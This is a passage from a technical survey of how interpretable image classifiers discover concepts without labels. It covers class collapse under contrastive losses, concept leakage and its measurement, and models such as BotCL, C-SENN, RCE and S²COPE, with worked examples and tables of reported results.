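Any two classes have the same value for one concept and opposite values for the other two, so their inner product is −1, which equals $-3/(4-1)$. A different-class pair has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-1}) = 0.313$, and a same-class pair has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-3}) = 0.049$. No other activations can lower the average loss for either kind of pair.

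Each concept in this code is active for two classes, as a real part might be. But the loss does not depend on which classes share a concept. If B and C swapped codes, the loss would be the same and concept 1 would group A with C. The fact that several classes share a concept is therefore not evidence that it marks a part, even though a person who saw concept 1 activate for A and B might well find something they have in common.

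The contrastive loss discourages one kind of empty concept, a detector that responds to a single class. Suppose there is one such detector per class, so that $k = n$ and each class activates only its own unit. Two classes then disagree on two concepts and agree on the other $k-2$, so their inner product is $k-4$. For four classes, this is 0, and a different-class pair has a loss of 0.693. For 50 classes, it is 46, and the pair's loss is about 46, while the floor is about 0.31. The loss is so high because, after rescaling, a concept absent from both classes counts as agreement.

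Rare parts have the same problem. If each of 50 concepts were active for only 10 of the 200 species, the average inner product between species would be about 40. The average reaches its minimum only when each concept is active for exactly half the species. Few bird parts divide the species that way, though an arbitrary grouping always can.

With a realistic number of concepts, the loss penalizes differences between images of the same class less. Two photographs of one species that disagree on 15 of 50 concepts have an inner product of 20, which gives a loss of about two billionths. BotCL can therefore learn concepts that switch off when a branch hides the wing. With only three concepts, one hidden part would raise the loss for a same-class pair from 0.049 to 0.313.

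With 200 species and 50 concepts, the contrastive loss cannot reach its minimum for every pair of classes. Some pairs of ±1 codes would have large positive inner products, so the contrastive loss alone may be lowest with a fixed vector per class whose entries are closer to zero. BotCL's quantization loss pushes those entries back towards ±1.

### Which terms push towards parts

Two of BotCL's other losses depend on what the highlighted regions contain. The consistency loss penalizes a unit for highlighting a wing in some species and reeds in others, which the digit code above would probably require. The distinctiveness loss penalizes several units for highlighting the same region, such as the head, to produce different digits of a code. The attention mechanism also helps somewhat, because a unit can only activate by highlighting some part of the image.

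These pressures are limited. The consistency loss averages cosine similarities, which range from −1 to 1, so with its default weight of 0.01 it can change the total loss by at most 0.02. Each cell's features also depend on much of the photograph, so a unit could highlight similar-looking wings in every photograph even if its activation depends on the species.

The feet concept that Wang and colleagues found in their bird model is some evidence that BotCL's concepts do not encode only the class. Most species share this concept, so it raises the inner product of nearly every different-class pair, and the contrastive loss alone would discourage it. Something else in the training or the pretrained backbone must have favoured it.

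### Proofs of class collapse

*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a version of a more common contrastive loss. This version compares each image with all the others in a batch and keeps every vector at a fixed length. The loss is lowest exactly when all images of a class collapse to a single point and these points form a regular simplex, where every point is equally far from every other. If the squared length of the vectors is $k$, the inner product between two classes is then $-k/(n-1)$, the same lower bound as in the BotCL calculation.

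The proof assumes that all classes are equally common and that the number of classes exceeds the number of vector dimensions by at most one. Four classes in three dimensions are at this limit, but 200 species in 50 dimensions exceed it. BotCL's loss also differs from the one in the proof, although Graf and colleagues expect similar results for related losses. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same collapse for another loss variant and adds that altered copies of one image end up at the same point.

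Graf and colleagues show that the ordinary classification loss has the same minimum as the contrastive loss when the vectors have a limited length, so removing the contrastive loss would still leave a pull towards a class code. In their experiments on standard image datasets, networks trained with the contrastive loss came closer to full collapse, and networks close to it usually classified new images well. Collapse is still bad for concepts, because a collapsed vector retains nothing specific to the individual photograph.

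Collapse is avoidable, however. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives which training settings preserve some variation within each class, and its experiments agree with the theory. But that variation could also reflect lighting or background, so preventing collapse does not by itself ensure that the learned concepts correspond to parts.

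### Evidence from trained models

De Santis and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to track what the concepts of several models retained during training. In most of the models they compared with their own, the concepts' information about the class, $I(C;Y)$, rose while their information about the image, $I(C;X)$, fell. They note that this happened even in SENN and the reconstruction version of BotCL, whose losses explicitly require the concepts to represent the image.

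If the image determines the class, the two quantities are related by

$$I(C;X) = I(C;Y) + I(C;X\mid Y).$$

The last term measures the information the concepts carry about an image beyond its class, such as whether the wing is visible. When the total falls and the class term rises, the last term must fall by more than the class term rises. It is zero in a pure class code, which for 200 equally common species holds only the $\log_2 200 = 7.6$ bits that identify the class.

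So the concepts in SENN and BotCL moved closer to encoding the class, but the measurement doesn't show that they encode only the class. A model also loses information about the image when it stops recording the colour of the sky, and this may improve its concepts. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for continuous activations. Its exact value is generally infinite without noise or rounding, so the size of the change depends on the estimation method. The direction of the change is more informative than its size, and it casts further doubt on the idea that a reconstruction loss is enough to keep concepts tied to the image.

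Some researchers treat similarity within a class as a sign of quality. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, score a model by taking two images of the same class and dividing the number of concepts they share by the number found in either:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C^{x_i}\cap C^{x_j}|}{|C^{x_i}\cup C^{x_j}|}$$

They call this score concept fidelity. The table gives average scores for SENN, BotCL and their own model, RCE, a modified SENN with contrastive training. The models learned mostly from images in one style and then classified images in another style, named in the first column.

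| Images | SENN | BotCL | RCE (full version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| House numbers | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Artistic images of objects | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A pure class code would score a perfect 1.0, because every image of a class would activate the same concepts. Accurate part detectors would score lower. For example, if one photograph of a bird shows the head, wing and tail, and another shows only the head and tail, the overlap is 2/3. A model that activated the same concepts for every image of every class would also score 1.0.

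SENN's score of 0.21 on artistic images suggests that its concepts depended heavily on the individual picture, which would make them poor reasons for assigning a class. But the high scores of BotCL and RCE are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because both models train on losses that directly reward similar activations within a class. Sinha and colleagues also set the number of concepts equal to the number of classes, so each concept could simply detect one class. Comparing the overlap within a class with the overlap between classes would rule out a model that activates the same concepts for every image, but not one whose concepts just encode the class.

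ProtoPNet explicitly assigns each prototype to one class, so the reader knows in advance which class it supports. Each prototype corresponds to a patch from a training image of that class. It may therefore show a real part, such as a yellow head, but another species with a yellow head would have its own prototype for it.

Prototypes that each belong to one class are a poor match for attributes that many classes share. When De Santis and colleagues matched learned concepts to CUB's attributes, ProtoPNet's F1 score was only 0.28, lower than those of BotCL and SENN. If 20 equally common species have black wings, a unit that perfectly detects the black wings of one of them finds a twentieth of the relevant images, so its F1 score is only about 0.10. ProtoPNet's low score is therefore weak evidence about whether its prototypes show real parts.

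### Leakage in models with concept labels

Class codes are closely related to leakage, which researchers have mostly studied in models trained with concept annotations. A class code encodes only information about the class, while a leaky concept also has a meaning of its own.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset with every 4 and 5 removed. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept activations. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

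This happens because an activation between 0 and 1 measures how close an image comes to being a 4, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The activation for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept network had not been trained on the odd-or-even labels. Earlier that year, Margeloiu and colleagues had traced leakage to training the concepts and the classifier together and suggested training them separately, but this experiment showed that separate training doesn't prevent leakage.

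In another experiment, closer to unsupervised discovery, Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the class depended on whether at least two were true. They trained a model with labels for only two of the concepts. The model scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although a model using only the true values of those two concepts could score at most 0.875. Each of the two concept units also carried information about the unlabeled third concept.

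The researchers then added a free unit, hoping it would learn the missing concept. It did not do so consistently, and in some runs it picked up information about the two labelled concepts. Adding a free unit was not enough for the model to learn the unlabelled concept cleanly, even in a problem with only three concepts.

Rounding activations to 0 or 1 limits leakage less than one might expect. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses binary concepts and reports no leakage in its experiments. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless binary concepts captured a good deal of information about the images. The eight-digit species code is an extreme example, since it is entirely binary and fully identifies the class.

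### Tests that need concept labels

Later researchers turned these demonstrations into scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms. If $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat C_i$ is the model's activation for it, there is leakage from the class when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y),$$

and leakage from another concept $j$ when $I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$. The comparison matters because true concepts also carry information about the class. A yellow-head unit should help to identify yellow-headed blackbirds, but not more than the actual presence of a yellow head does.

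Parisini and colleagues describe an example in which the class is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When they gave the concept labels very little weight in training, the distribution of the first concept's activations looked more like that of the class than that of the concept. They list weak concept supervision and an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes of leakage, and models that discover their concepts have no concept supervision.

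Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the same comparison with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. They fit the tree to the true binary concepts, then check whether the model's graded activations can divide the resulting groups further. If they can, the activations contain class information that the true concepts lack, and the tree shows which images this affects.

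In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measure leakage on a scale from 0 to 1. They order the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They then train one linear classifier to predict the class from the true values of the first few concepts, and another to predict it from the model's activations for those concepts. They repeat this with more and more concepts. The leakage score is how much better the classifiers trained on activations perform, on average.

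A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports Parisini and colleagues' two scores for four kinds of model trained on discovered concepts. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage from the class and 0.012 for leakage between concepts. An energy-based model scored 0.002 and 0.000, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of its concepts. These figures come from a single training run.

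All these scores require the true value of each concept. A concept that a model discovers by itself has no such value until someone decides what the concept means. People could name a unit "black wing", label a sample of photographs for black wings and calculate any of the scores, but the result would depend on the name. A unit that responds to black wings and dark backs would appear leaky under that name and less so under a broader one.

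### What researchers can try without concept labels

Some useful tests need only class labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on a model's concept activations and compared its accuracy with the model's own. For concept embedding models, which attach a vector to each concept, the new classifier reached 69.7% on CUB and the model itself 76.9%. Part of the model's accuracy therefore came from information that a linear classifier can't recover from the activations, which are the only numbers a user sees. The same comparison would measure how much SENN depends on its relevance network.

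They also rounded the activations and retrained the classifier, which shows how much class information lies in the values between absent and present. But a binary class code passes both tests, because the classifier uses only the activations and rounding leaves a binary code unchanged.

Changing the image is more revealing. The table shows what to expect from a single unit that highlights the yellow head in each of the three situations.

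| Change to the photograph | Part found in one species | Detector for the whole species | Unit in a class code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the head | Activation falls | Little change if the rest identifies the species | Little change if the rest identifies the species |
| Cover the wing and tail | Little change | May fall | May change |
| Put the head on another species | Activation rises | Depends on which species the model now recognises | Depends on which species the model now recognises |

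Saralajew and colleagues ran the covering test on models trained with concept labels. They blurred the body part that a concept referred to and compared the effect with blurring a random area. In concept embedding models, blurring the part lowered the concept's activation, which ranges from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average, and blurring a random area produced half that drop. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have seen a different prediction with almost the same concepts.

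They also built a model that calculates each concept activation from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the source of the evidence is known exactly. When they trained it on species-level concept labels, the patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often calculated wing, body and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many birds. With separate labels for each photograph, the patch was near the correct part for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts.

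This result is relevant to BotCL, whose contrastive loss also treats all photographs of a species alike. It suggests that small patches alone don't solve the problem, because a small patch of the head can be enough to identify the species. Small patches do limit how much class information reaches the concepts, though. When Saralajew and colleagues replaced a backbone that takes in the whole image with one limited to 33-pixel patches, a linear classifier's accuracy on the concept activations fell from 72% to 43%.

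Their covering test used CUB's concept labels and part positions, but a researcher could instead cover the region that a discovered concept highlights. Covering other parts of the bird is just as important, because if hiding the head switches off a unit that highlights the wing, the unit isn't responding to the wing alone. Covering equal-sized patches elsewhere provides a control, since any blurred image differs from the ordinary photographs the network was trained on.

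Moving a part into an image of another class would distinguish the three situations most directly, but this is hard to do convincingly with photographs. A yellow head pasted onto a sparrow has the wrong size and lighting, and the visible seam could itself change the activation. Artificial images avoid this problem because the program that generates them can place any shape in an image of any class. A unit that responds to a shape should then do so regardless of which other shapes are present.

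### The defence of leakage, and a reply

Not everyone regards leakage as a fault. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete. For example, a model restricted to labelled concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles if nobody labelled scales. The developer must then accept lower accuracy or let the missing information through in some other way.

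In this defence, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the model's representation keeps class information that is in the image but missing from the labelled concepts. Localization means information about a labelled concept stays in the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong class predictions made after every labelled concept is set to its true value.

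The main example uses CUB with only 22 labelled concepts. A strict bottleneck, limited to these concepts, identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional free units, trained with the extra loss, reached 73.3% and predicted the labelled concepts almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most important units for each species and found that the two models shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two training runs of the strict model. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

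This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its labelled concepts much as a strict model does. It is weaker evidence that the explanation as a whole can be trusted, because the additional 26 percentage points of accuracy depend on units that nobody has interpreted. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts also explains only part of the task and is less accurate.

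In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a concept can increase the average error by any amount, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The original defence of the two conditions included the caveat that they don't guarantee useful corrections, because the classifier also has to use the information properly. The new theorem is stronger because it holds even for the best possible classifier on the uncorrected representation.

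Correcting a concept can do harm because it changes one part of the representation while the rest stays fixed. Suppose a model regularly misses the yellow head in photographs taken against the light, and its free units record the lighting. The classifier can learn that "no yellow head, against the light" usually means a yellow-headed blackbird. If a person corrects the head concept to "present", the classifier receives a combination it has rarely or never seen in training, and its answer may get worse.

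Verghese and colleagues focus mainly on partial corrections, since few people will check hundreds of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss applies only to the case in which someone has corrected all of them. In Verghese's experiments, that loss reduced the harm corrections did to predictions in that case, but did not reliably prevent it when people corrected only some concepts. Verghese and colleagues add a loss that penalises each correction that makes the prediction worse, and find that the two losses together greatly reduce the harm.

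Both losses require the true concept values during training, so neither applies directly to models that discover their own concepts. The defence also assumes that some units have a reliable meaning and that the leaked information exists alongside them. In a discovered class code, no unit has such a meaning, and a person looking at the photograph cannot tell whether an activation is wrong.

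## Comparing images without class labels: C-SENN, RCE and S²COPE

BotCL's contrastive loss favours class codes because it treats any two photographs of the same species as a match. A contrastive loss can also work without class labels if it matches each photograph only with an altered copy of itself. A marsh wren's eyebrow stripe survives a light crop or a change in brightness, so a concept for the stripe should have about the same activation in both versions, while different photographs should produce different activations.

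### Two views of one photograph

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, do this with a system called SimCLR. From each of the $N$ photographs in a training batch, it makes two views by cropping at random, resizing, distorting the colours and blurring. A network turns every view into a vector $z$. If $i$ and $j$ are the two views of one photograph, the loss is

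$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner for view $i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in similarity counts.

Suppose the batch contains one photograph of a marsh wren and one of a yellow-headed blackbird, which gives four views. The two wren views have a similarity of 0.8, and each blackbird view has a similarity of 0.2 to the first wren view. With $\tau = 0.5$, the fraction is $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+2e^{0.4}) = 0.62$ and the loss is 0.47. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same similarities give a fraction of 0.995 and a loss near zero.

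If the blackbird is replaced with a second marsh wren, a pure class code gives all four views the same vector, so the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10 at any temperature. The loss therefore penalizes class codes only when two photographs of the same class are in the same batch. With ten digits, this happens constantly. With 200 equally common bird species and batches of 64, a given photograph shares its batch with another of its species only about 27% of the time.

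This loss also penalizes accurate part concepts, because two wrens showing the same parts will have similar activations. The loss is lowest when the activations identify the individual photograph, and the reeds behind the bird can help with that as much as its eyebrow can.

### What the alterations remove and what they leave

Chen and colleagues got better features by applying the loss to the output of a small extra network, which they discard after training. C-SENN and RCE apply their contrastive losses directly to the concept activations, so the activations themselves must not depend on whatever the alterations change.

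The choice of alterations partly determines which concepts the model can learn. For example, two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that counting how many pixels had each intensity was enough to match them. Distorting the colours blocks this shortcut. Stronger distortion raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR's features from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, although it slightly lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels. But a concept layer trained to give the same activations after a colour change may learn to ignore colour altogether, and then it would miss useful bird concepts such as "yellow head".

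Cropping leaves much of the background in place. In *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021) trained a contrastive network without labels on photographs in nine broad categories, then trained a linear classifier on its features. The classifier's accuracy was 89.2% on ordinary test images, 81.0% when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from their own category, and 60.3% when the backgrounds came from random categories. Since both of the last two tests involve pasting, the 21-point gap between them comes from what the background shows. Contrastive training may not be the only cause, because the linear classifier also learned from photographs in which background and category are correlated.

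Mo and colleagues then used the contrastive network to locate the main object and blended in a background from another photograph before making the views. This raised the result from 60.3% to 66.9%, or to 72.0% with the objects' true outlines. On CUB, their localization method marked branches as well as birds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes a similar remedy, in which an image generator generates several backgrounds around one object and the loss matches the resulting images.

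Better views still don't determine what each unit means. The loss depends only on similarities between vectors, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) proves that any rotation of an optimal solution to such a loss is also optimal, and *CCAR* (2026) notes that contrastive losses with class labels have the same problem. So instead of one unit for an eyebrow and another for a brown back, the model could learn two units that each mix both, as in SENN. Restricting the activations, for instance to non-negative values, helps prevent this mixing.

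### From a decoder to an object detector

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, wanted to use SENN on driving scenes to predict whether a car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The original SENN would not run on images as large as these, because its decoder needs many parameters and its stability term needs the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel.

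Their modified version, M-SENN, starts with a pretrained network $h$ that feeds both the concept layer and the relevance network, so the stability term can use derivatives with respect to the features $h(x)$ instead of the pixels. This shrinks the table of derivatives to 1.4% of its former size for bird images and 0.07% for driving scenes.

A small network called a discriminator, $d$, replaces the decoder. It receives the concept activations $c(x)$ of one image along with the features of either the same image or another image $x'$, and it learns to output 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

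$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dis}} = \big(d(c(x),h(x)) - 1\big)^2 + d(c(x),h(x'))^2$$

The concepts need only enough information to identify their own image, much less than they would need to reconstruct it. This already compares images without class labels, but concepts that only encoded which photograph they came from would meet the requirement. For sparsity, M-SENN keeps only the few largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Shrinking all the activations would satisfy SENN's sparsity penalty but has no effect on this rule.

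M-SENN misclassified 19.1% of CUB's birds, compared with 19.9% for the supervised bottleneck. Linear probes on its concepts predicted the human attributes with an error of 0.053, against 0.031 for the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had found an error of about 0.09 for an ordinary network, so M-SENN's concepts seem closer to human ones than ordinary features are. However, concepts that only encoded the species could also do well on this test, because CUB's attribute labels are assigned by species.

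Sawada and Nakamura also built a model with both labelled and free concepts. On the driving scenes, a single free concept responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars in front. On CUB, they replaced more and more of the labelled concepts with free ones. Accuracy hardly changed, but the match with human attributes fell much as it did in a model where those concepts were removed and not replaced. The free concepts helped to classify the birds without learning the missing attributes.

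*C-SENN* attributes M-SENN's unclear driving concepts partly to the discriminator, whose true-or-false judgements do little to keep similar scenes close together. Two contrastive terms take its place. The first does use labels, pulling together the concept vectors of scenes that call for the same action. The label-free term comes from a method called Barlow Twins and compares each scene with an altered copy. To make the copy, an object detector draws boxes around things such as cars and traffic lights, and white noise replaces nearly everything outside the boxes. Let $R_{jk}$ measure how closely concept $j$ in the original scenes follows concept $k$ in the copies, with 1 for a perfect match. The loss is

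$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = \sum_j (1-R_{jj})^2 + \lambda \sum_{j\neq k} R_{jk}^2 .$$

When noise replaces the sky, a concept for red lights keeps its activation, so $R_{jj}$ stays near 1, but a concept for overcast skies loses the pixels it relies on. If its $R_{jj}$ drops to 0.2, it adds 0.64 to the loss. The noise removes background that a crop would leave in, provided the detector recognises the relevant objects.

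The second sum penalises correlation between concepts. This reduces duplication but doesn't ensure that each unit represents a single feature, because units that mix two features can also be uncorrelated.

C-SENN gives the label-based term a weight of 1.0 and the Barlow Twins term a weight of 0.001, so training probably depends mostly on the labels. The table shows the average F1 score over the four driving actions.

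| Model | Trained with concept labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No | 0.367 |
| M-SENN | No | 0.539 |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | No | 0.618 |
| M-SENN plus labelled concepts | Yes | 0.658 |

C-SENN and the concept bottleneck performed almost equally, each doing better on two of the four actions. This is a good result for C-SENN, because the bottleneck had 21 human concept labels for every scene. C-SENN's heat maps were also tighter than M-SENN's. One concept marked traffic signals, another the right-hand side of every object, and another the bottom of every object.

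None of the 21 human labels describes the right-hand side of things, and C-SENN's concepts correlated only weakly with any of the labels. *C-SENN* suggests that inspecting such concepts could lead to new insights, and the space to the right of other cars may matter for a right turn. But the experiments involved no human judges, so it is equally possible that people would struggle to name the concepts.

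### Telling concepts apart by their excerpts

Barlow Twins separates concepts by when they activate. EDUCE, an earlier model, separates them by the evidence they rely on. Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, designed it mainly for text. For each concept, the model picks an excerpt of three to ten words from a document and decides from that excerpt whether the concept is present. A linear classifier predicts the document's category from the resulting zeros and ones. Another classifier receives only the excerpts and has to tell which concept each one was for. If $s_c$ is the excerpt for concept $c$, and $z_c$ is 1 when the concept is present, this adds the loss

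$$-\sum_c z_c \log p(c \mid s_c).$$

If two concepts both select phrases about share prices, the classifier can't distinguish their excerpts and the loss rises. The classifier's target labels are the concepts' index numbers, so nobody has to annotate anything.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer tested this on encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, using ten concepts. After training, they fitted a new classifier to predict the concept from excerpts of the test documents. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 26% when the original model was trained without the extra loss. The extra loss lowered category accuracy only from 97.4% to 97.0%. When a sparsity penalty was strong enough to make the excerpts nearly as distinguishable, category accuracy fell to 84%.

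However, excerpts can be easy to tell apart for trivial reasons. One concept included phrases such as "is a genus of crane fly" and "is a red portuguese wine grape", which share only their grammar.

In a small test on images, EDUCE used patches instead of phrases. It learned from 3,000 photographs of birds, cats and dogs and classified 91.6% of the test images correctly with ten concepts. Six of the ten were each associated with a single animal, two per animal. The extra loss does not discourage such concepts, because dog patches and bird patches look different anyway. With only three such dissimilar classes, the test can't show whether a unit detects a muzzle or a dog.

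### RCE: concepts that carry over to another style

Sinha and colleagues designed RCE for classifiers that have to move from one style of image to another, such as from computer-rendered vehicles to photographs. They argue that concepts learned in one style pick up noise that belongs to that style. RCE keeps SENN's concept encoder $F$, relevance network $H$ and decoder, and adds a selection network $T$ that predicts the class from the concepts alone. The prediction is

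$$\hat y = \omega_1\, A\big(F(x)\odot H(x)\big) + \omega_2\, T\big(F(x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each activation by its relevance score and the network $A$ combines the products. The weights are equal for digits, and 0.8 and 0.2 for objects.

The selection network should favour the concepts that matter most for the prediction. It also partly fixes a weakness in SENN's design, since concepts that always equal 1 would be useless to $T$, which does not use the relevance network's output. But the explanation is harder to read because $A$ has two layers and $T$ has three, so the concepts' contributions no longer simply add up.

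RCE applies SimCLR's alterations to the images and a contrastive loss to the concept activations, with a temperature of 0.5. Two other loss terms use class labels. The first penalises activations that are far from their class's prototype, which is a weighted average of the activations for five images in the old style and one in the new. The second rewards similar activations within a class. Sinha and colleagues matched the number of concepts to the number of classes so that every class would have at least one concept.

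In the transfer tests, the models learned from many labelled images in one style and a few in a new style. The table gives percentage accuracy in the new style. The last row gives the average accuracy across 12 pairings of four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and photographs) for 65 kinds of office object.

| Old style → new style | Plain network | SENN | BotCL | RCE without extra terms | RCE with prototypes | RCE with prototypes and contrast |
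|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → house numbers | 16 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 23 | 23 |
| House numbers → MNIST | 92 | 92 | 38 | 92 | 94 | 95 |
| Rendered vehicles → photographs | 49.4 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 53.4 |
| Office objects, average | 66.2 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 67.3 |

On house numbers, the label-based prototypes account for the whole gain. On vehicles and office objects, nearly all of the gain appears only when the view-based contrast is added, and prototypes alone lowered accuracy in seven of the 12 office pairings. Sinha and colleagues report no results for contrast without prototypes, so its separate effect is unknown. Their baselines also need some caution, because the figures for Sawada and Nakamura's combined model match those of the plain network to the last decimal in all 12 office pairings, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce.

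In one of their side experiments, they raised the weight of the prototype term from 0.1 to 1. The average distance between an image's activations and its class prototype fell from 0.18–0.32 to about 0.01, so the activations contained little information beyond the class. Accuracy in the new style also fell in all 12 office pairings, for example from 60.2% to 55.1% in the pairing from photographs to clip art. Collapse onto a class code therefore seems to reduce accuracy when the images change style.

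The example images for some concepts look promising. One concept groups round faces, including alarm clocks and rotary telephones, and another groups the flat screens of televisions and monitors. But these groupings don't rule out a class code, because its units can also group several classes. Good transfer doesn't rule it out either, since a detector for whole clocks that works on both drawings and photographs would transfer just as well.

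### S²COPE: proposing concepts in words

C-SENN and RCE leave people to work out what each unit means. S²COPE begins with words. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, use a vision-language model, which can write about pictures, to propose concepts, and CLIP to judge how well the proposals fit. For each unlabelled image $x$, the proposer writes 16 descriptions. CLIP gives each description $c$ a similarity $s(c,x)$ to the image, and the description's score is

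$$R(c,x) = \frac{s(c,x)}{\tau} - \log\sum_{x'} e^{s(c,x')/\tau},$$

where $x'$ runs over all the images in a batch, including $x$. This is the same kind of comparison as in SimCLR's loss, with the sign reversed and a description in place of the second view. In a batch of 1,300 bird photographs, "small bird" fits every image about equally well and scores $\log(1/1300) = -7.17$. Suppose "white stripe above the eye" has a similarity of 0.35 to its own image and 0.25 to all the others. At the temperature of 0.07 that Xiang and colleagues use, it scores −5.74.

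The scores then train the proposer. From the 120 possible pairs of descriptions for an image, S²COPE selects the 16 with the largest gaps in score. With $c_w$ as the better description and $c_l$ as the worse one, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(c_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_l\mid x)}\Big),$$

a method called direct preference optimization. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the proposer writes a description, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability before the current round. The loss falls as the proposer becomes more likely to write the better description relative to the worse one. Xiang and colleagues repeat the cycle ten times.

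They compare descriptions with the original images because they don't want to decide in advance what a concept should ignore. In their tests, adding crops, colour changes or blur to the scoring lowered accuracy from 83.5% to between 80.8% and 82.7%. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/260, which suggests 260 test images, so the differences would be two to seven images.

To classify a new dataset, the trained proposer describes the dataset's training images, and the resulting phrases form a fixed list. An image's concept activations are its CLIP similarities to those phrases. Only the linear classifier, which is trained on these activations, uses class labels. The proposer was trained on only 1,300 unlabelled wildlife photographs. For each dataset, the table compares the trained proposer with the best of four earlier methods and with the same proposer before training.

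| Dataset | Best earlier method | Before training | S²COPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 73.9 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 82.1 | 74.8 | 85.1 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxy shapes) | 53.6 | 54.1 | 66.5 |
| Gravity Spy (gravitational-wave signals) | 83.1 | 60.8 | 83.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 71.0 | 65.3 | 79.3 |
| OrganCMNIST (CT scans) | 78.9 | 68.1 | 91.4 |
| OrganMNIST3D (CT scans) | 65.2 | 58.4 | 70.2 |
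| FairFace (age groups) | 53.5 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

S²COPE came first on all eight, by 7.4 points on average, although the earlier methods used class names or labels. It beat the untrained proposer by 8 to 23 points, so the training makes the phrases more useful to a classifier.

It is less clear that the gain comes from the phrases' meaning. Training also increased the number of distinct phrases, and with enough phrases of any kind, a linear classifier can recover most of what CLIP's image vector contains. An equally long list of random phrases would be a useful comparison. CLIP may also rate "white stripe above the eye" highly for any marsh wren, even one facing away from the camera, in which case the activation indicates the species rather than a visible stripe.

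Ten volunteers compared phrases from before and after training for 39 images and preferred the later ones 96% of the time. The images were not a random sample, and the volunteers judged descriptions, not activations. They were also instructed to count any phrase about the background as low quality. The contrastive score doesn't penalize such phrases, so an unusual background can raise it as easily as an unusual bird.

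The proposer does not distinguish background from subject, which proved useful in a medical test. In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, many harmless lesions appear next to coloured calibration patches, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Without any hint about patches, the proposer produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", which would give anyone reading the list reason to question their relevance to cancer.

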